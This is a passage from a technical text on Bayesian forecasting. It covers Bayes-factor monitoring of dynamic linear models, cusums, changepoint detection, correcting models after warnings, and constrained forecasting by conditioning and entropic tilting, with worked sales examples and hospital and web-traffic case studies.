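| Step | Single factor $H$ | Local factor $L$ | Run length | Overall factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Model satisfactory |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Model satisfactory |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.2 | Evidence carries forward |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 2 | 0.36 | Warning, then reset |
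| 5 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.23 | Evidence carries forward |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 2 | 0.20 | Evidence carries forward |
| 7 | 3 | 1.66 | 3 | 0.60 | Concern cleared |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.30 | Evidence carries forward |

Neither of the poor forecasts at steps 3 and 4 would have caused a warning alone. Their combined factor is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, which is below 0.135, and the run length of 2 shows that the trouble began at step 3. The overall factor stays above 0.135 throughout because it also includes the good forecasts at steps 1 and 2.

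After the warning, the forecaster or an automatic rule adjusts the model, and the monitor starts again from $L = 1$. Without this reset, evidence already acted on could set off further warnings. At step 7, a good forecast outweighs the two slightly poor ones before it. If its factor had been 1.5 instead of 3, the local factor would have been 0.83, and step 8 would have lowered it to 0.41, with a run length of 4.

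The run-length threshold matters because a DLM adapts while the evidence builds up. Suppose sales move from 100 to 108 and stay there. Ignoring noise, the forecast errors in the first four weeks are 8, 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1 units. Against a mean shift of 2, the local factor falls from 0.30 to 0.17 and then 0.16, before it rises to 0.24. It never falls to 0.135, but a run-length threshold of 4 gives a warning in the fourth week.

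### Choosing the alternative

For the drift described earlier, the choice of alternative determines whether the company gets a warning. Once the forecasts are 7 units too low, each standardised error is 1.4. If the alternative is a mean shift of 2, each factor is 0.45, so the local factor is 0.45, then 0.20, then 0.09, and the warning comes in the third week. If the alternative is a fourfold spread, each factor is about 1.6, so the local factor never falls below 1, the run length stays at 1, and no warning comes however long the drift lasts. After ten weeks of forecasts 7 units too low, the overall factor would still favour the routine model by about 107 to 1.

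The spread alternative fails here because its formula uses only the square of the error, which ignores the fact that all the errors had the same sign. A milder inflation helps somewhat. With $k = 1.5$ each factor is 0.87, so their product would take 15 weeks to reach 0.135, but the run length would reach a threshold of 4 in the fourth week. An error smaller than one standard deviation never counts against the model, however mild the inflation.

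An inflated spread suits series that may jump in either direction. Oakley used one with $k = 3$ in predicting which heart surgery patients would have a severe and lasting drop in urine output within 12 hours. The threshold was 0.135, and the monitor also gave a warning if the local factor stayed below 1 for three hours in a row. Each warning triggered an automatic correction. Twelve hours into their stay, 1,947 of the 2,389 patients in the validation group were still in the unit, and 61 had such a drop. The model predicted 153 without monitoring and 82 with it. At 48 hours, 54 patients had a drop, and the model predicted 46 without monitoring and 48 with it.

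That is a clear improvement in the early totals, but monitoring may not be the only cause, since Oakley also raised the discount factor for the level from 0.8 to 0.9. Totals can also agree even when the predictions are for the wrong patients.

Chen and colleagues used a wider spread for visits to the Fox News website. They counted visitors' moves between 22 groups of pages every half minute, and could monitor each flow separately and in parallel. On one morning in February 2015, traffic from the home page to world news rose sharply after about 23 minutes, and the monitor triggered three adjustments within a few minutes. The run length alone triggered two later adjustments, at about 32 and 48 minutes, which suggested a gradual drift. The team chose this extreme case to show the method at work. Traffic from the home page to science news, which they considered more typical, needed only two adjustments.

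West (1986) built the alternative by power discounting, which raises the prior density of the state to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and rescales it. For a normal distribution, this divides the variance by $\alpha$. The company's level has a prior variance of 5, so the alternative forecast has variance $5/\alpha + 20$, where 20 is the variance of the noise in the sales, which discounting doesn't change.

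Billio, Casarin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Outlier Detection for Matrix–variate Models*, extend this approach to observations that are whole tables of numbers, such as trade between countries. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the verdict on an observation depends on $\alpha$. Sales of 110 illustrate this:

| Power $\alpha$ | Standard deviation of the alternative forecast | Factor for sales of 110 |
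|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 8.4 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 22.8 | 0.68 |
| 0.001 | 70.9 | 1.94 |

The same sales figure can count against the routine model when the alternative is set at 0.1 and in its favour when the alternative is set at 0.001, which makes it vaguer. A very vague alternative spreads its probability so thinly that the routine model can give the observed figure a higher probability even when its forecast was poor. A forecaster who makes the alternative vague in order to be open-minded therefore makes the routine model's failures harder to detect.

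Billio and colleagues propose three remedies. The minimum Bayes factor uses the $\alpha$ least favourable to the routine model, which gives 0.45 for sales of 110. An integrated factor averages over many values of $\alpha$. They prefer the calibrated factor, which sets $\alpha$ and the thresholds from the error rates the user will accept and leaves an inconclusive zone between the thresholds.

They illustrate these factors with 100 simulated tables, of which they disturbed only the 80th. The minimum factor gave positive evidence against three tables. The integrated factor gave positive evidence against only the 80th, but its results depended heavily on the weights in the average. With the calibrated factor, the inconclusive zone ran from 0.84 to 1.16, and the 80th table fell below it. About 16 other tables had factors between 0.84 and 1, so a threshold of 1 would have flagged them too.

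### False alarms and delay

With a mean shift as the alternative, West's monitor is a cusum. Taking logarithms of the update rule gives

$$\log L_t = \log H_t + \min(0,\; \log L_{t-1}), \qquad \log H_t = \frac{h^2}{2} - h e_t$$

Now define $S_t$ as $-\log L_t / h$, or zero if that is negative. The rule becomes

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t - \frac{h}{2}\right)$$

This is the cusum from earlier in the section with an allowance $c = h/2$. Its limit is $d = -\log \tau / h$, where $\tau$ is the threshold for the Bayes factor. A shift of $h = 2$ and a threshold of $\tau = 0.135$ make $c$ and $d$ both equal to 1.

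Harrison and Veerapen (1994), in *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums*, use decision theory to connect model monitoring with cusums. They treat a one-sided cusum as a sequence of sequential tests, in many cases Wald's sequential probability ratio tests. Wald's test collects data until the ratio of two models' probabilities crosses an upper or a lower boundary. A cusum never finally accepts the routine model, but starts a new test whenever the evidence favours that model. Harrison and Veerapen begin with a normal mean and extend the argument to dynamic models. Harrison (1999), in *Statistical process control and model monitoring*, derives a monitor from loss functions that the user specifies through two quality levels. In most applications, this monitor also reduces to cumulative sums.

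The link makes existing results on the performance of monitors relevant. *CUSUM from a Bayesian Perspective* (Andreou, 2009) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that, of all monitors with the same average time between false alarms, the cusum is the quickest to detect the shift it was designed for. The proof does not cover shifts of other sizes, but a cusum does nearly as well when the shift is close to the intended size.

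Andreou also simulated the Bayesian version. For a shift of two standard deviations and a threshold of 0.135, false alarms occurred about once every 36 observations, and a real shift took an average of 2.8 observations to detect. At a threshold of 0.01, false alarms occurred about once every 475 observations, and detection took an average of 4.0. These detection times seem to count the starting point as an extra observation, because even a shift of four standard deviations took 2.07 observations to detect in the same simulations, although the first observation after such a shift would nearly always cross the threshold. The real delays are therefore probably nearer 1.8 and 3 observations.

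With a threshold of 0.135, a retailer with 5,000 products would get about 139 false alarms a week from a monitor for upward shifts, and about 278 if it added one for downward shifts. Checking them at five minutes each would take 23 hours of staff time. With a threshold of 0.01, the two monitors together would produce about 21 false alarms a week, which would take less than two hours to check.

Lowering the threshold appears to delay detection by only one more week, but Andreou's simulated shifts persist in full, while a DLM gradually adapts to a jump. When the company's sales rise from 100 to 110, the standardised errors before noise are 2, 1.6, 1.28 and 1.02 in the first four weeks, and they keep shrinking. The local factor reaches its minimum of 0.022 in the fourth week, so a threshold of 0.01 misses the jump unless noise pushes the factor lower. The retailer must therefore choose between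 many false alarms and missing moderate jumps, to which the model will adapt slowly on its own.

Decision theory gives a way to choose. Following the rule that Andreou takes from Bayesian testing, the company should act as if the model had failed when

$$H < \frac{\text{cost of a missed failure}}{\text{cost of a false alarm}} \times \frac{\text{probability of failure}}{\text{probability of no failure}}$$

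Both probabilities are the ones assigned before the observation. If 1 per cent of weeks bring a failure and a missed failure costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10 × 0.01/0.99, or about 0.1. A company that sells perishable food might choose a higher threshold than one that sells screws, because unsold food soon loses its value.

Forecasters often take a threshold from Harold Jeffreys's verbal scale for Bayes factors. Oakley cites Jeffreys for treating 0.135 as strong evidence, but in the version of the scale that Andreou gives, strong evidence begins at 0.1 and 0.135 is only substantial. Neither label reflects how many false alarms the staff can handle, so simulated error rates or stated costs are a better basis for choosing a threshold.

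### Changepoint detection

Bayesian changepoint detection gives a probability that something has changed, whereas a monitor only gives a warning. Gundersen, in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, explains a widely known version that Ryan Adams and David MacKay introduced in 2007. Their method tracks a probability distribution for the time since the last change. They call this time the run length, but West uses that term for a simple count.

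Each new observation leads to the following steps:

1. For each possible run length, calculate the density of the observation, using only the data since that supposed change.
2. Multiply it by the previous probability of that run length and by the probability that no change occurs now. This gives the weight for a run that is one observation longer.
3. Add up the corresponding weights for a change now, which sends the run length back to zero.
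4. Rescale all the weights so that they add up to one, and update the parameters for each run length.
5. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts for all the run lengths.

The user has to supply the probability of a change, called the hazard, and a prior distribution for the parameters after a change. In the standard version, the data between changes are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

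A variant for the sales example can let the level drift between abrupt changes. Suppose each week has a 1 per cent chance of an abrupt change that affects that week's sales, and that after a change the forecast still has a mean of 100 but a standard deviation of 20. If sales are then 115, the probability that a change has just occurred rises from 1 to 15 per cent. The next forecast has a mean of 104.6, compared with 103 for the routine model. If sales are 115 again the following week, the probability is 70 per cent that a change occurred in the first week, 1 per cent that it occurred in the second, and 29 per cent that there was none.

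West's monitor with a fourfold spread would have given a warning after the first week, with a factor of 0.06. If the prior odds were 99 to 1 in favour of no change, that factor would still leave them at nearly 6 to 1. The warning therefore means that the week deserves someone's attention, not that the model has probably failed.

Changepoint detection uses the evidence more fully because it averages over all the possible dates of a change, while West's local factor picks the single starting date that looks worst for the routine model. It also adjusts the forecasts gradually, without waiting for a threshold, but it requires more assumptions and more computation. The number of possible run lengths grows by one with each observation, so after 1,000 weeks the basic method has to track 1,001 run lengths for each product, while West's monitor stores only two numbers. A company that wants its staff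 to investigate changes would still need a threshold for the probability of a change.

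## From a warning to a correction

A warning from a monitor shows that recent forecasts were poor, but it doesn't explain why or correct the model. A person or a rule still has to decide how to treat the latest observation and how much to increase the uncertainty about the model's parameters. West and Harrison's 1986 paper combines monitoring with correction and includes a method for rejecting outliers automatically and adapting a model to abrupt changes.

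### The cycle

For the company's weekly sales, the cycle has five steps:

1. Warn. Compare the latest Bayes factor, the local factor and the run length with their thresholds.
2. Diagnose. Check whether the latest figure crossed the threshold by itself or only the accumulated evidence did.
3. Set aside. Leave a figure that crossed the threshold by itself out of the update. Keep the figure if the warning came from accumulated evidence, because several moderately poor forecasts in a row are unlikely to be a string of outliers.
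4. Widen. Raise the variance of the state for one period, usually by cutting the discount factor. After setting a figure aside, widen next week's prior. Otherwise widen this week's, so that the current figure gets more weight.
5. Reset. Return the monitor to its neutral state.

In the earlier example of sales that settle at 108, the run-length warning comes when the forecast has only reached 103.9. The usual update would move the level to 104.7. Cutting the discount factor from 0.8 to 0.12 for that week raises the updating weight from 0.2 to 0.625, which moves the level to 106.5.

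### Waiting for a second figure

One week of sales at 130 is not enough to distinguish an outlier from a change in level, because 30 extra units of either noise or level produce the same total. Billio and colleagues therefore treat the Bayes factor as a test for any model failure, whether an outlier or a structural change.

The next figure usually settles the question. If 1 per cent of weeks contain a fluke and 1 per cent a lasting shift, as assumed earlier, the two explanations are equally probable after the first 130. If sales are 130 again, the odds are about 410 to 1 in favour of a shift. If they return to 100, the odds are about 480 to 1 in favour of a fluke. If they are 115, the question remains open because the odds are only 4 to 1 in favour of a shift.

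The cycle therefore sets the first figure aside and widens the next forecast, but the amount of widening matters because, in Oakley's version, the next observation has to pass the same test. Suppose the company uses an alternative with a fourfold spread and a threshold of 0.135, and cuts its discount factor to 0.12 after the first 130. The second forecast then has mean 100 and standard deviation 7.9. Another 130 is still 3.8 standard deviations away, so the monitor rejects it too. The forecast isn't wide enough for the model to accept the figure until the third week, when the level jumps to 128.4. Over four weeks the company runs short by about 92 units, compared with 89 without a monitor.

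Adding 100 to the variance of the level works better here. The second 130 gives a Bayes factor of 0.14, which barely passes, and the level moves to 125.2 a week earlier. A company could also prevent the rule from setting aside two figures in a row that miss the forecast in the same direction.

### Carrying several explanations at once

A multi-process model considers all the explanations at once and gives each a probability. Harrison and Stevens introduced two classes of these models in 1976. In the first class, one DLM is right throughout, but nobody knows which. In the second, a different DLM may apply at each time point, which suits a series with occasional flukes and shifts.

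Oakley's example of the second class uses four DLMs to model a patient's urine output. The routine model applies with probability 117/120. The other three, each with probability 1/120, allow for an outlier, a change of level and a change of growth respectively. The outlier model multiplies the observation variance by 1,000, and each change model cuts one discount factor from 0.9 to 0.01. Oakley chose these values for illustration rather than estimating them.

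The number of possible histories grows quickly. With four models there are 16 histories after two observations and more than a million after ten. The usual remedy is to keep the histories separate for one further observation and then merge them. Let $i$ be the explanation for the previous observation and $j$ the explanation for the latest one. For a single level with known observation variance, the merged mean and variance are

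$$m(j) = \sum_i p(i \mid j)\, m(j,i)$$

$$C(j) = \sum_i p(i \mid j)\left\{C(j,i) + [m(j,i) - m(j)]^2\right\}$$

Here $p(i \mid j)$ is the probability of the earlier explanation given the later one. These formulas give the normal distribution closest to the mixture in Kullback–Leibler divergence. The squared term adds variance when the explanations imply different means.

Merging the distributions too soon would discard the distinction the method is meant to preserve. After the company's first figure of 130, the estimated level is about 100.3 if the figure was a fluke and 128.8 if it was a shift. A single normal distribution would have a mean of 114.6 and a variance of about 215, so its peak would be at a level that is unlikely under either explanation.

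When the explanations are kept separate, the next forecast has two peaks, and the best order depends heavily on the buyer's costs. A buyer who loses four times as much on a missed sale as on an unsold unit should order about 130 units. If those costs are reversed, the order should be about 99. The simple cycle sets aside the figure, which is its only evidence of where the new level might be. Its forecast is centred on 100 with a variance of 126, so the first buyer would order about 109.

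In Oakley's example, the patient's output jumped at hour 25 to 1.10 millilitres per kilogram of body weight, when the routine model's forecast range was about 0.27 to 0.45. The outlier and change models together then had nearly all the probability. An hour later the reading was 0.35, and the probability that the jump had been an outlier rose almost to 1. At hour 71 the output jumped again. An outlier was again the more probable explanation at first, but a change of level remained possible, and the next reading confirmed a change from about 0.29 to 1.15.

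This flexibility requires a lot of computation for forecasts several steps ahead, because each future period may also bring an outlier or a change. A forecast six hours ahead with four models has $4^7$, or 16,384, components. Oakley describes a compromise that follows a 1985 paper by Ameen and Harrison. The routine model makes the forecasts while the alternatives update in the background. A warning from the monitor starts the full mixture, which runs until the routine model's probability is close to 1 again.

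Other methods lie between the cycle and the full mixture. *Multivariate stochastic volatility with Bayesian dynamic linear models* (2008) describes an approach by Salvador and Gargallo that compares the current model with a set of alternatives and adopts whichever performs best. It considers several diagnoses but acts on one at a time. In *Trend and Variance Adaptive Bayesian Changepoint Analysis and Local Outlier Scoring*, Wu and Matteson (2020) use a DLM that estimates changepoints and outliers together, without relying on a short list of explanations. Its priors pull most changes towards zero but let a few be large. They found that parameters shared by the whole series were inadequate for most real applications, so they added parameters for each time step. Their model also lets the noise variance change over time, so a turbulent period need not look like a run of outliers.

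### Letting costs decide

An automatic intervention is decision-guided when a rule or loss function stated in advance determines whether and how to change the model. West describes Bayes factors used this way as tracking signals "in a decision analysis context". A fixed threshold such as 0.135 is already such a rule, but it leaves the losses unstated.

The cost-based threshold that Andreou gives makes them explicit. A one-period calculation, simplified for illustration and not part of West and Harrison's scheme, shows where that threshold comes from. Let $\pi$ be the probability of a change before the week's sales arrive, and $q$ the probability afterwards. Leaving a changed model alone costs $C_M$, and correcting a sound model costs $C_F$. The right decision costs nothing in either case. The expected cost is then $qC_M$ if the company does nothing and $(1-q)C_F$ if it corrects the model,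 so it should correct the model when

$$\frac{1-q}{q} < \frac{C_M}{C_F}$$

By Bayes' theorem, the left-hand side is the Bayes factor $H$ for the routine model times the prior odds against a change, $(1-\pi)/\pi$. Rearranging gives

$$H < \frac{C_M}{C_F} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

With a 5 per cent chance of change, the prior odds of change are 1 to 19. If a missed change is twice as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 2/19, or about 0.11. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9/19, or about 0.47.

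| Cost ratio | Threshold | Error that triggers a correction | False alarms a week among 5,000 unchanged products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 13.9 units | 27 |
| 9 | 0.47 | 10.7 units | 165 |

The last two columns assume a fourfold spread as the alternative. The same formula can be used to find the cost ratio implied by a conventional threshold. A threshold of 0.135 is right for a company whose missed changes cost 2.6 times as much as false alarms if the chance of change is 5 per cent, or about 13 times as much if the chance is 1 per cent.

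The calculation leaves out the option of waiting. A company that does nothing this week can still correct the model next week with better evidence, so the loss from a missed change depends on how soon the monitor would detect it. Harrison addressed this in 1999 with a monitor whose loss functions cover a whole run of monitoring.

Rules can also change a model's structure. West reports a method that he and Gruber developed for share prices. Each company's model uses the prices of a small set of other companies as predictors. Each day one promising candidate enters a warm-up group and one fading predictor leaves a cool-down group, so that nothing enters or leaves abruptly. In an example for the company 3M, the set held 20 predictors from about 400 candidates. West considers daily changes overkill, since a change is worth making only when it should help. He also calls the current version of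 the method somewhat ad hoc.

### Web traffic at Fox News

Chen and colleagues applied the cycle to visitors moving around the Fox News website. Their data cover two hours a day on six days in February and March 2015, for users in North America's Eastern time zone. The 22 groups of pages gave 528 flows to monitor in parallel, including arrivals and departures.

The team used its suggested thresholds of 0.1 and 4. The routine models had baseline discount factors between 0.9 and 0.99, and a warning cut the baseline to 0.1. The actual discount factor also depended on how much information the model had about a flow. It moved towards 1 when the model had little information, because heavy discounting would make the estimates for sparse flows erratic.

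In the two flows shown in the published results, the forecasts follow traffic again after each correction. The team did not report how much the corrections improved forecast accuracy, or how often the monitors gave false alarms across all 528 flows. Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would mean about five false alarms every half minute. The study also did not test whether advertisers, the intended users, made better decisions. Chen and colleagues say that in live use "much more can and should be done" at the time of an intervention.

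One addition would be a better diagnosis. If fewer visitors reach the entertainment pages, the cause may lie in the flow from the home page alone or in the appeal of entertainment generally, and comparing warnings across flows can help to tell these apart. The team's second model does this by splitting each flow rate into four factors:

$$\phi_{ijt} = \mu_t\,\alpha_{it}\,\beta_{jt}\,\gamma_{ijt}$$

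These are the activity of the whole site, the tendency of visitors to leave page group $i$, the attraction of group $j$, and the specific affinity between the two.

*Bayesian Dynamic Modeling and Monitoring of Network Flows* (Chen, Banks and West, 2018) extended the work to 237 page categories and more than 56,000 flows, counted every five minutes on one day. Traffic from online games to video games rose sharply at about four in the afternoon. From then until midnight, the affinity between the two categories averaged about six times its usual level, which shows that the rise was mostly specific to that pair.

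In the same study, two unusually low counts for visitors staying in arts and entertainment pulled the uncorrected running estimate down at about four o'clock. A retrospective analysis repaired the estimate using later data, but that would have been too late for an advertiser buying space at the time. The new model also included a growth term, and it forecast nearly all flows better than the earlier model, which lagged whenever traffic rose or fell steadily. The missing growth term may therefore have caused some of the earlier warnings about gradual drift. If the same correction keeps recurring, the model probably needs to change.

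West adds that forecasters could use outside information to anticipate some changes that a monitor would otherwise have to detect. A news site's editors, for instance, know when they are about to publish a major story.

### Urine output after heart surgery

Oakley's hospital study tested the cycle on many more series, using records of adults who had heart surgery at the University Hospital of South Manchester between January 2013 and November 2017. Of 3,370 eligible patients, 981 served to develop the model and 2,389 to validate it. The aim was to predict severe oliguria, a urine output below 0.3 millilitres per kilogram per hour for six hours in a row. Each hour the model calculated the probability that the next six readings would all fall below that limit, and classed the patient as high risk if the probability reached 0.8.

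A warning from the monitor cut the discount factors for level and growth from 0.9 to 0.12. When a single reading had triggered the warning, Oakley also sought to ignore that reading by lowering the discount factor for the observation variance from 0.95 to 0.8. By Oakley's formulas, this is a weak way to ignore a reading. With a variance estimate worth 20 observations and an error of four standard deviations, the new estimate is only about 8 per cent larger than it would be without the change.

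The table compares the number of patients who developed severe oliguria within 12 hours with the numbers the model predicted.

| Hours in the unit | Patients remaining | Observed cases | Predicted without monitoring | Predicted with monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1,947 | 61 | 153 | 82 |
| 24 | 1,694 | 57 | 91 | 61 |
| 36 | 1,137 | 51 | 40 | 44 |
| 48 | 909 | 54 | 46 | 48 |
| 72 | 545 | 35 | 30 | 30 |

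The improvement was greatest in the first day, when many patients' output falls as a normal response to surgery and then recovers. The routine model responded slowly to the recovery. However, Oakley did not test monitoring separately from the higher discount factor for the level.

The study also doesn't show whether monitoring helped to identify the right patients, because Oakley reports individual outcomes only for the version without it. That version classed 202 patients as high risk, and 18.3 per cent of them later needed a machine to do the work of their kidneys, compared with 1.5 per cent of the rest. The typical warning came three hours before severe oliguria. These results are useful for assessing the DLM, but not the cycle.

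Treatment makes the predictions harder to judge. About 15 per cent of the high-risk patients received drugs to increase urine output within six hours of the classification. If a drug worked, a correct warning would look like a false one. The study used old records, so it could not test whether doctors who saw the warnings would have treated patients sooner or better.

The choice of 0.8 also shows why it helps to state how serious each kind of error is. By the reasoning of the one-period rule, waiting for a probability of 0.8 makes sense if a false warning is four times as serious as a missed case. The clinicians chose 0.8 to keep false warnings rare, yet they considered missed cases the more serious error. Oakley allowed for this by choosing discount factors that reduced missed cases, but lowering the probability threshold would have been more direct.

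### Scoring the forecaster

The same Bayes factors can judge a person's intervention, provided that the company keeps the unaltered model running beside the altered one. When the manager expected a competitor to leave, the intervention changed the forecast from a mean of 100 and variance of 25 to a mean of 125 and variance of 125. If sales had stayed at 100, the Bayes factor in favour of the unaltered model would have been

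$$\frac{p(100 \mid \text{unaltered})}{p(100 \mid \text{altered})} = \sqrt{\frac{125}{25}}\;\exp\left(\frac{25^2}{2 \times 125}\right) \approx 27$$

If the company had started with odds of 4 to 1 that the manager's forecast was better, the odds would now be nearly 7 to 1 against it. Most of the evidence about an intervention comes from the first figure after it. A second week at 100 would multiply the odds against the manager's forecast by only 1.5, because the altered model would already have come down to 104.

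The intervention widened the forecast and raised its mean, and the company can score these two changes separately. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of the intervention against three alternatives: the unaltered model, a forecast with the same extra variance but a mean of 100, and the mixture that allows 1 per cent each for flukes and shifts.

| Sales | Against the unaltered model | Against widening alone | Against the mixture |
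|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5.4 | 0.0006 | 0.008 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 110 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.3 |
| 130 | 27 million | 33 | 222 |

Sales of 75 would favour the intervention over the unaltered model because of the extra variance, even though the manager predicted a rise and sales fell. Comparing the intervention with widening alone reveals the mistake. The figure of 27 million for sales of 130 is also misleading. It is so large because sales that high are practically impossible under the unaltered model, and one such success would outweigh five failures at 27 to 1. Against the mixture, two failures would outweigh one success. A company that wants to know whether its managers add anything to an automatic system should test their interventions against that system.

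A manager can also escape criticism by being extremely vague. Suppose the manager expects a rise of 25 units but adds 10,000 to the variance instead of 100. The forecast then has a standard deviation of about 100. A monitor with a fourfold spread measures each error against that standard deviation, so it would give no warning unless sales exceeded about 394, and even sales of zero would count as evidence for the model.

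Comparing densities with those of a fixed alternative shows some of the disadvantage of a vague intervention. If sales are 130, the data favour the manager's original intervention over the vague one by 8 to 1. If sales stay at 100, they favour the unaltered model over the vague intervention by 21 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 over the original. The vague intervention therefore does worse than the original when the news is right and only slightly better when it is wrong.

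After one sales figure, the vague model's standard deviation falls to about 6, and the monitor works normally again. But if a person or an automatic rule widens the forecast every few weeks, the forecasts may remain too imprecise to plan by even though the monitor seldom gives a warning. A company should therefore record how often and by how much it widens its forecasts, as well as how often the monitor gives a warning.

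## Imposing a total, target or other partial constraint

Outside information is often less complete than in the examples so far, where the sales manager knew which product the news concerned and roughly how far its level would move. It may be only a partial constraint, which fixes one feature of a forecast and leaves the rest open. For example, a finance director may set one budget for all products, head office may forecast total revenue without dividing it up, or a planner may ask what each store would sell if the region's total rose by 10%. Yanchenko and colleagues include such constraints in the information that a forecasting system should be able to use.

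In *Perspectives on Constrained Forecasting*, West gives two examples from supermarkets. A chain may plan a promotion in all its stores and set a target for the extra revenue. Or it may have a company-wide forecast from a separate model that allows for inflation and customer growth, which the store models leave out. In both cases the chain still needs a figure for each group of stores.

Suppose the company forecasts next month's sales of two products, A and B, as independent normal distributions. A has mean 100 and variance 100, and B has mean 50 and variance 25. Their total therefore has mean 150 and variance 125, a standard deviation of 11.2. Someone now imposes a total of 165.

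| Method | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Variances of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100 | 50 | 100 and 25 |
| Conditioning on the total | 112 | 53 | 20 and 20 |
| Tilting the mean of the total | 112 | 53 | 100 and 25 |
| Least-squares point forecast | 107.5 | 57.5 | Not revised |

All three methods produce forecasts that add up to 165, but the split and the remaining uncertainty differ because 165 means something different in each method.

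### When the total is an observation

Conditioning keeps only the outcomes in which sales add up to the given value $b$ and rescales their probabilities. For normal forecasts the result is

$$E(y_i \mid Y = b) = m_i + \frac{c_i}{q}(b - M), \qquad \operatorname{Var}(y_i \mid Y = b) = v_i - \frac{c_i^2}{q}$$

Product $i$ has mean $m_i$, variance $v_i$ and covariance $c_i$ with the total $Y$, which has mean $M$ and variance $q$. Because A and B are independent, each product's covariance with the total equals its own variance. A accounts for 100 of the total's variance of 125, so it receives 12 of the 15 extra units.

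The variances fall to 100 − 100²/125 = 20 for A and 25 − 25²/125 = 20 for B. They must be equal because, with the total fixed, any change in A is offset by an equal and opposite change in B.

This is the right calculation if 165 is the actual total. The company may learn last month's total takings from its bank before the tills report sales by product. Economists often face the same situation, because statistical agencies publish some figures before others. *Forecasting Using Relative Entropy* (Robertson, Tallman and Whiteman, 2002) gives such release lags as a routine reason for adding information to a forecast. An early figure comes from the process the model describes, so Bayes' theorem applies to it.

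Bayesian forecasters have conditioned on totals since the 1970s. An early example is Green and Harrison's 1973 work on fashion sales for a mail-order company.

### When someone imposes the total

West objects that forecasters use the same formula for totals that nobody has observed. Conditioning treats 165 as a random draw from the model's distribution for the total, and so as evidence about A and B. A target or a figure from another model is not such a draw. West concludes that conditioning is generally not justified when someone imposes a value, and that choosing a forecast to accompany that value is more naturally a decision than an inference.

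If the directors would have set a sales target of 165 whatever customers wanted, the target is equally probable at every level of demand and so carries no information about it. The directors may intend to reach the target by promoting B alone, in which case sensible forecasts might be 100 for A and 65 for B. Conditioning on the target would instead give most of the increase to A, only because A's sales are harder to predict.

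The objection is weaker for some "what if" questions. If a planner wants to know how sales would divide if the total happened to reach 165, the formula gives the conditional probability they need. But if the company pushed the total to 165, the result would depend on how it did so. The planner's wording often doesn't make clear which case they mean, so the forecaster should ask.

A head-office forecast falls between a target and an observation because it may be evidence about the total without being the total itself. If head office's errors have a variance of 25 and are independent of the model's, the forecaster can treat its forecast of 165 as a noisy observation of the total. The updated total is then 150 + 15 × 125/150 = 162.5, with forecasts of 110 for A and 52.5 for B. This is ordinary Bayesian learning and West's argument doesn't rule it out, but the forecaster needs a record of head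 office's past accuracy.

### Entropic tilting

Entropic tilting replaces the original forecast distribution with the closest one that meets a stated condition, such as a mean total of 165. The forecaster does not have to treat the total as known. Robertson and colleagues brought the method to economic forecasting from work on asset prices.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a list of possible outcomes with original probabilities $p_i$ and new probabilities $f_i$, it is

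$$K(f, p) = \sum_i f_i \log\frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Let $s(y)$ be the quantity whose mean the forecaster wants to fix, here the total, and $b$ the required mean. The solution takes three steps:

1. Minimise $K(f,p)$ subject to $\sum_i f_i\, s(y_i) = b$ and $\sum_i f_i = 1$, with a multiplier $\lambda$ for the first condition and $\kappa$ for the second.
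2. Set the derivative with respect to each $f_i$ to zero, which gives $\log(f_i/p_i) + 1 - \lambda s(y_i) - \kappa = 0$.
3. Solve for the new probabilities: $f_i \propto p_i \exp\{\lambda s(y_i)\}$. Then choose $\lambda$ to make the mean equal to $b$.

The same form holds for continuous distributions, with densities in place of probabilities. Tallman and West (2022), in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*, also give a proof without calculus. For any other distribution $g$ that meets the condition,

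$$K(g, p) = K(g, f) + K(f, p)$$

This holds because $\log(f/p)$ is a constant plus $\lambda s(y)$, and $s(y)$ has the same mean under $g$ as under $f$. $K(g,f)$ cannot be negative, so no such $g$ is closer to the original than $f$.

In the example, $\lambda$ is 15/125 = 0.12. A simulated month with total sales of 160 gets $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times the weight of one with 150. Multiplying a normal density by an exponential moves its mean by $\lambda$ times its variance and leaves its variance unchanged. A's mean therefore rises by 0.12 × 100 = 12 and B's by 0.12 × 25 = 3.

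The means match those from conditioning, but the total keeps its standard deviation of 11.2. A warehouse manager who accepts a 1 per cent risk of running out of space would plan for 191 units after tilting and for exactly 165 after conditioning. If 165 is only someone's expectation, a warehouse planned for 165 units would be too small about half the time.

Robertson and colleagues work out the normal case in general and show that conditioning is the limit of tilting. If the forecaster fixes the total's variance as well as its mean, and sets that variance to zero, the usual conditional distribution appears. Smaller and larger variances fill in the range:

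| Variance set for the total | Variance of A | Variance of B | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 100 | 25 | 0 |
| 25 | 36 | 21 | −0.58 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | −1 |

The means are 112 and 53 in every row. Tilting thus lets the forecaster state how firm the total is, but like conditioning it splits the increase between the products according to their past variability, so it resolves only half of West's objection. If the company will promote B alone, tilting the total gets the split as wrong as conditioning does, and the forecaster needs a further constraint on B.

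Tilting also sets the mean of the total to exactly the imposed value, here 165, and gives the model's own forecast of 150 no weight. When the forecaster instead treated head office's figure as evidence with a variance of 25, the total moved only to 162.5, because the model's forecast kept some weight.

### What a tilt does to the running model

Robertson and colleagues note that a tilt can be read as a change to the prior, because each simulated outcome comes with simulated values of the model's parameters and the new weights apply to both. In a DLM, tilting a forecast therefore also changes the distribution of the state.

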